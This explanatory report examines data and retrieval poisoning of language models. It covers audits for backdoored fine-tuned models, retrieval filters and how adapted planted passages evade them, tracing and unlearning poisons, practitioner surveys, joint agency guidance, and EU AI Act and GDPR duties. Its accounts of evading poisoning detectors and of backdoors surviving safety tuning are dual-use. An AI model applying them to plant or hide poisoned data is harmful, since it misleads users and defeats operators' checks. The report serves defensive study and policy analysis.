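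The audit first gives the original and fine-tuned models the same text from 141 tasks and compares their probabilities for the next token. If these are p and q, and m is their average, the difference is ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the audit then samples 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks with the largest average difference. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

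The audit identified the poisoned task in 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. In 53 Llama models the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, and the audit found 45 of those. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

False alarms rose steeply when Sun and colleagues skipped the first stage and searched the answers for all 141 tasks. The audit then flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because each extra task was another chance for a harmless phrase to pass the threshold. Even with the shortlist, most alarms would be false if poisoning were rare. If one fine-tuned model in 100 were poisoned, and the audit caught 54% of those while flagging one clean model in 30, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

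The audit also depends on a task list that includes the poisoned task. When the researchers removed that task, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The insurer could list the types of claim its customers ask about, but its provider would have to give it access to the original model and at least the five most likely tokens at each step.

### Filtering fetched passages

A retrieval filter examines only the few passages fetched for each question, so it can use a slower check than a filter for a whole training corpus. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes filters that check for contradictions between passages, unusual influence on the answer, odd signals in the search model or untrustworthy sources.

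One of the leading filters, described in *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025), measures how much each passage influences a language model's answer. It uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. The filter adds up the weights from the answer to each passage and converts the totals into percentage shares. If the shares vary too much, it removes the passage with the largest share.

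Suppose one planted passage among ten gets 30% of the attention and the others get about 7.8% each. The average share is 10%, so the variance is (20² + 9 × 2.2²) / 10 ≈ 44. This exceeds the researchers' threshold of 26.2, so the filter removes the planted passage. If the operator cannot see a model's internals, as with GPT-4o, a smaller open model can compute the attention instead.

When one of ten passages was planted, attacks on unfiltered systems succeeded up to 88% of the time. The filter reduced the average success rate to about 6%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean questions by 4–6% on average. Choudhary's team then optimised planted passages to avoid the filter. These succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% of the time (7 of 20 questions) in the worst settings. The attacker needed access to the model's internals and the other nine passages, and each question took roughly two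 to five hours of computing.

The filter assumes that planted passages are a minority and that at least two genuine ones support the correct answer. If a rule appears only once in the insurer's database, the genuine passage may attract the most attention and the filter may remove it. Kumar and Sahaym also note that the planted text in these tests usually repeated itself, which may have made it easier to detect. They note false-alarm rates of 5% to 45% for the filter.

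*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that looks for several planted passages that support each other. The filter fetches ten passages, drops near-duplicates, groups the rest by similarity and removes the most suspicious group of three or more. A group is more suspicious if it is large and its passages are similar to each other and to the question. An attacker who knew how the filter worked chose five passages that were less alike and succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the filter.

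This filter would work poorly for the insurer. It never removes a group of fewer than three, so it would leave a single letter with the false ninety-day deadline in place. It might also remove the policies with the correct thirty-day deadline, because several of them are worded similarly. When Jiao and colleagues added genuine passages that paraphrased each other, the filter removed 35.6% of the genuine passages, and accuracy was 72% instead of 90%.

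### What the filters actually detect

Many published results may depend on how researchers wrote the planted passages. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed that at least 8 of the 21 evaluations they surveyed used passages containing the user's question, as PoisonedRAG's do. Another 5 used passages that had an unusual length or repeated text.

Researchers deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the poisoned passages, but RAGuard, an earlier filter, missed 76%, up from 19%. TrustRAG, which looks for clusters, missed 7%, up from none, although it also removed 15% of the genuine passages.

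Filters that flag unpredictable text have a similar weakness. One missed only 6% of medical passages written from a template but all of PoisonedRAG's more fluent passages. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found such a filter ineffective against text in a normal clinical style.

A filter can also rank passages well but still miss most of the planted ones. Kumar and Sahaym built a scorer that caught every planted medical passage, then padded the passages to normal length with shuffled words. A planted passage still scored higher than a genuine one about 95% of the time, but the scorer missed 98.6% of planted passages because their scores had fallen below its fixed threshold. With a threshold that flagged 5% of genuine passages, it missed 32% of planted ones. An operator can recover some of the lost detection by setting the threshold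 on its own genuine passages, if it accepts the false alarms.

### Tracing and deleting a retrieved record

Staff can look up the passages behind a wrong answer in the retrieval log, then remove them one at a time and repeat the question to see which removal changes the answer. This fails if two planted passages support the same answer, because either one is enough to produce it.

In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for influential keywords that recur across the fetched passages, then check whether they affect the answer. They report strong detection with six models on three question sets. Earlier tracing methods appear in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) and in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025). According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey,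 tests of both methods used planted passages that contained the target question, so the methods may be less accurate without that clue.

Deleting the passage stops it from influencing new searches, provided no copy remains. The insurer should also delete the letter from the bucket, or the indexing software may restore the passage that night. Staff should then repeat the question and check other letters from the same sender.

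### Repairing a trained model

Influence functions estimate how a trained model's output would change if a particular training record had counted slightly less. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues found that even advanced versions of these functions could not reliably link a poisoned output to the records responsible.

Retraining on a clean dataset removes the effect completely. However, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left unidentified can put the trigger back into the new model. If the contractor had planted 500 examples and the data team found 80% of them, the remaining 100 could still be enough, since Souly's team needed no more than 90 for GPT-3.5. The insurer would be safer discarding all the contractor's examples and fine-tuning the provider's original model again, which takes far less computing than pretraining.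 This would not help if the backdoor came from the provider's pretraining data.

Further tuning takes less compute but is less certain to work. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 115 experiments in which defenders planted a harmless backdoor to displace an unknown one, then removed their own through more training. The first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors can survive safety tuning, and considers attackers who design queries to reactivate the remaining traces.

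Pawelczyk et al. (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that approximate removal methods, known as unlearning, currently offer "limited benefit over retraining". *Position* (2026), which discusses what should count as unlearning, explains that poisoning is a hard test because it trains a general behaviour into a model, and the model can keep that behaviour even after it stops reproducing the poisoned examples.

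Unlearning may not succeed even when every poisoned record is known. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on image models under that condition, and the results varied with the type of attack. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

### Attackers who know the defence

Retrieval filters greatly reduce known attacks and still help against attackers who know about the filters. Avoiding detection can weaken an attack. Sun and colleagues tested their audit against 12 attacks that varied the wording of the planted content to escape it. All 12 became less effective, and the audit caught the two that still worked well.

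Other results give reason for pessimism. Phantom Transfer survived a judge that had been given an exact description of how it worked, and one of Sun's earlier attacks stayed effective while evading the search for repeated phrases. Deleting one question from each planted passage quadrupled RAGuard's misses.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the attacker adapts.

| Defence | Measure | Ordinary attack | Attack altered to avoid detection |
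|---|---|---|---|
| Attention filter (Choudhary and colleagues) | Attack success | About 6% | 22% on average |
| GuardRAG (Jiao and colleagues) | Attack success | 6% | 23% |
| RAGuard (Kumar and Sahaym) | Planted passages missed | 19% | 76% |

The increases are only approximate. Choudhary's team, for example, tested adapted attacks on a smaller set of questions and favoured questions where earlier attacks had worked. The effort put into adapting attacks also ranged from hours of computing per question to deleting one sentence. As a safeguard, *TriShieldRAG* (2026) first confirms that every altered passage gets past the detector, because a clumsy attempt at evasion could otherwise make a defence look strong.

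The two sides also disagree about how low a success rate has to be. GuardRAG's 23% is a large improvement on 77%, but a claimant can send more than one letter. If each letter had an independent 23% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 73% of the time, unless staff noticed an earlier letter and blocked the sender.

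## Surveys, official guidance and law

No law or official guideline sets a maximum success rate for such attacks. European law requires security that is "appropriate" to the risk, and the most detailed joint guidance on AI data lists ten practices without specifying how well each must work. For many organisations, such a limit would not matter yet. Only about a quarter of UK businesses that use or are considering AI say they have any security practices for it.

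### What practitioners know and worry about

In 2020 a team led by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Most of the engineers and incident responders they spoke to lacked the skills to secure their systems, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), an interview study modelled on Kumar's. In later interviews by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important. Yet 24% had not heard of any of four common kinds of attack, including poisoning, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). These figures measure awareness rather than how exposed the systems are, since an engineer who has never heard of poisoning may still work with well-secured storage.

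In *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners how they used AI, including where their data came from and who had access to it. They compared the answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. All six were relevant to some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had more access or knowledge than practitioners' systems would allow. Some of the retrieval experiments have this weakness too. In PoisonedRAG, for example, the attacker knew the exact wording of users' questions.

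Machine-learning engineers and security professionals seem to worry about different things. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards* cites research in which machine-learning practitioners were most concerned about poisoning and model theft. In a 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace, 61% of respondents named exposure of sensitive data as a top concern, while 34% named risks to the model's integrity, such as poisoning. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the survey covered more than 1,500 security leaders, administrators and practitioners. Published incidents also include more leaks than attacks on integrity, though leaks are much easier to notice.

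### Official figures from the UK

The best recent sample comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The polling company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent UK businesses as a whole. The survey included questions about AI for the first time. About 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering doing so.

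Ipsos asked this combined 31% whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. Of these businesses, 24% did, 38% planned to have them within a year and 31% had no plans. The share among businesses already using AI could be higher, because the group includes some that had not started. It could be at most about 35% (0.24 × 31 / 21), which assumes that every business with such practices had already adopted AI.

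The question is also so broad that a rule against pasting customers' names into a chatbot would count as a practice, so the 24% is weak evidence of how many businesses check their training data. If about 650 businesses answered, random error alone would be around three percentage points either way. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, found the survey clear and insightful in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, but recommended that DSIT state such margins plainly.

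Answers about older controls are more informative because the questions were more specific. About 73% of businesses restricted administrator rights, and 88% kept some form of backup. Only 15% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, though 48% of businesses with 250 or more employees had done so. Uber, Notion and Cursor had data exposed through a supplier in the autumn of 2026. About a third of businesses monitored what users did on their systems (33% in one part of the survey report and 30% in another). The rest would struggle to find out who had changed a record.

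Self-reports can also be wrong about simple facts. Fourteen per cent of businesses said they held personal data without protection such as encryption or anonymisation, but follow-up interviews showed that a few organisations assumed their data was encrypted without knowing whether it was, particularly when a supplier held it.

### Has a quarter of industry been poisoned?

In a 2025 survey of 3,001 security managers in the UK and US, 26% said their organisations had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year, Sims reports in *Security Matters*. The research company Censuswide ran the survey for ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025).

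With 3,001 respondents, the survey's random error is under two percentage points, so the doubt is about what the managers counted as poisoning. Sims describes poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems. To report that correctly, a manager has to know that somebody deliberately changed training data and that a model learned from it. Investigators with full access to their own logs did not confirm such a change in any of the major incidents of 2023 to 2026. Many organisations also have no training set to poison. Most insurers in EIOPA's survey, for example, did not fine-tune generative models, although companies may train other kinds, such as fraud detectors.

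Some respondents probably counted wrong answers from a chatbot, attempted attacks or ordinary bad data as poisoning. Others may have answered no because they hadn't noticed that their data was poisoned. The true rate could therefore be above or below 26%, and the survey is better evidence of what managers believe than of what happened to their data. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 86% felt prepared to defend against poisoning, but published tests give little support for that confidence.

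### The joint guidance of May 2025

The guidance sheet *AI Data Security* comes from NSA, the US cyber security agency CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, meaning data that other people collected or that an organisation failed to protect after receiving it. The second is maliciously modified data. The third is drift, in which the data a working system receives gradually stops resembling the data it learned from. If the insurer began to cover electric cars, for example, its claims model would have to process repairs that were absent from its training data.

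Drift can happen without an attacker, but it can look like an attack. The agencies suggest that gradual changes in performance are more likely to come from drift and abrupt ones from an attack. That is reasonable for crude sabotage, but it would mislead an operator looking for a backdoor, because the poisoned models in experiments performed normally until the trigger appeared.

The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when the poisoned examples are few. In Souly's experiments, published later in 2025, the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly changed as the amount of clean data grew. Adding clean data should work better against a false claim that the new data contradicts.

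For data from the web, the agencies advise developers to trust an image's caption only if that caption appears on many sites. They also want model providers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, but a provider could truthfully certify this without ever checking its data. They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for it.

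The table lists the ten practices and the strongest evidence for each. "Judgement" means the advice rests on experts' reasoning, without a direct test or proof.

| Practice | Evidence | Where the evidence stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Judgement | No test compares poisoning rates between trusted and other sources |
| 2. Check integrity with hashes | Proved, if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Records that were false before hashing |
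| 3. Sign data and revisions | Proved, on similar assumptions; overhead tested | False records that the signer approved |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Tested for speed | The speed tests included no attacks |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Tested in retrieval; supported by incidents | Wrong labels and misuse by permitted users |
| 6. Encrypt data | Tested by decades of attempts to break the standard cipher | Intruders with valid credentials |
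| 7. Use certified storage devices | Judgement | The known incidents involved permissions and keys, not weak devices |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Proved for differential privacy | Strict settings cost a model much of its accuracy |
| 9. Erase drives securely | Judgement | Copies held by other people |
| 10. Reassess risks regularly | Judgement | No comparison of organisations that do and don't |

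The proofs cover narrow claims, such as that a file has not changed since someone signed it. Broader advice, such as choosing reliable sources, applies more directly to the ninety-day letter and the contractor's bad examples but is much harder to test. A practice that rests on judgement may still be worth following. Wiping a disk before selling it, for example, does not need an experiment to justify it.

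Access control has the most varied support. The agencies add the useful rule that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the insurer's assistant summarises a medical report, the summary and the chat archive that stores it need the same protection as the report. But none of the ten practices mentions vector databases or retrieval, so an insurer that followed the list literally could secure its training file and neglect the database its assistant searches for every question.

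### Lists and taxonomies

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers that gap. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models has one entry for data and model poisoning and another for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. The second entry includes leaks between users who share a database, text recovered from embeddings, and planted documents. The list helps a team remember what to check, but its ranking reflects contributors' judgement rather than a count of attacks.

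NIST's main contribution is a common vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so readers can see that two "poisoning" results may assume very different attackers. NIST has announced a correction to one page but has not issued a 2026 edition.

NIST is still preparing more practical instructions. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including training data and model weights. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The other planned parts cover language-model assistants, agents and AI developers. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies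 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The project is not limited to more powerful systems.

*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes what intruders do at each stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to damage. Its 2026.07 version lists vector databases among the systems an intruder may move into after breaking in elsewhere, and poisoned training data among the ways to keep access. It also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which roughly mean shown in research, shown on a realistic system, or used in a real attack. The grades distinguish laboratory results from real attacks, but they don't measure frequency, because a single real case is enough for the top grade.

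Guidance can help only organisations that read it. When asked in DSIT's survey where they had sought advice, just 1% of businesses named the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies behind the May 2025 sheet. More may get its advice indirectly, since 27% had consulted outside security or IT specialists.

### Poisoning under the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act is unusual in naming data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. The article also covers attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not mention databases that a model searches, but the general duty to resist outside interference would probably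 cover a planted passage that changes an answer.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

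The insurer's assistant would probably not count as high-risk. In insurance, the Act's list covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health policies, not answering questions about storm damage. If the insurer trained its own model to price health cover, Article 15 would apply to that model.

### Personal data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the claim letters whether or not an AI model uses them. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the measures.

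A personal data breach under the GDPR includes unlawful alteration as well as disclosure, so it covers both leakage and manipulation, but only of information about people. An intruder who changes a diagnosis in a claimant's medical report has caused a breach, but changing the storm deadline in the handbook normally doesn't count as one, even though it could harm far more customers.

Stolen embeddings may count as personal data under the GDPR, which covers information that could identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Morris's team recovered most patients' names from the embeddings of short medical notes, so an insurer would be unwise to assume that a stolen vector database contains no personal data just because it holds only numbers.

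The GDPR requires an organisation to report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches.

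The GDPR's 72-hour limit starts when a company becomes "aware" of a breach, which European data protection authorities take to mean reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A manipulation that nobody notices therefore does not start the limit. Even when a company receives warnings, the starting point can be hard to identify. Fireworks sent Notion increasingly serious messages on 2, 6 and 8 November, and only the last included real transcripts. For a company bound by the GDPR, the limit could end on 5, 9 or 11 November, depending on which message made it aware. The last date seems the most defensible, provided the company had investigated promptly after the earlier warnings.

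### How much checking is enough

Suppose the insurer's health-pricing model learns from 50,000 records. Staff could read every record, which would take about 833 hours at a minute each, read only the few hundred that a good detector flags, or read none and accept a contractor's certificate. Article 15 does not specify which of these is appropriate, and neither the GDPR nor the joint guidance gives a detection rate, a sample size or a limit on false alarms.

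Legislators had some reason to avoid numerical requirements. A fixed detection rate would soon be out of date, and a supplier could meet it by testing only against old attacks. But a vague duty makes it hard for an insurer to know in advance whether it has complied, and for a regulator to prove a breach.

Technical standards could settle part of this, because a company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the AI Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. *New DSIT survey on AI and software cyber security* reports that the UK government has supported a European standard for AI cyber security, EN 304 223, alongside its own code of practice. If such standards only require a company to have a process for checking data, the insurer could comply with a detector that misses most planted records. To prevent this, the standards would have to specify which attacks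 the detector must be tested against, including attacks adapted to avoid it, and how many false alarms it may raise.
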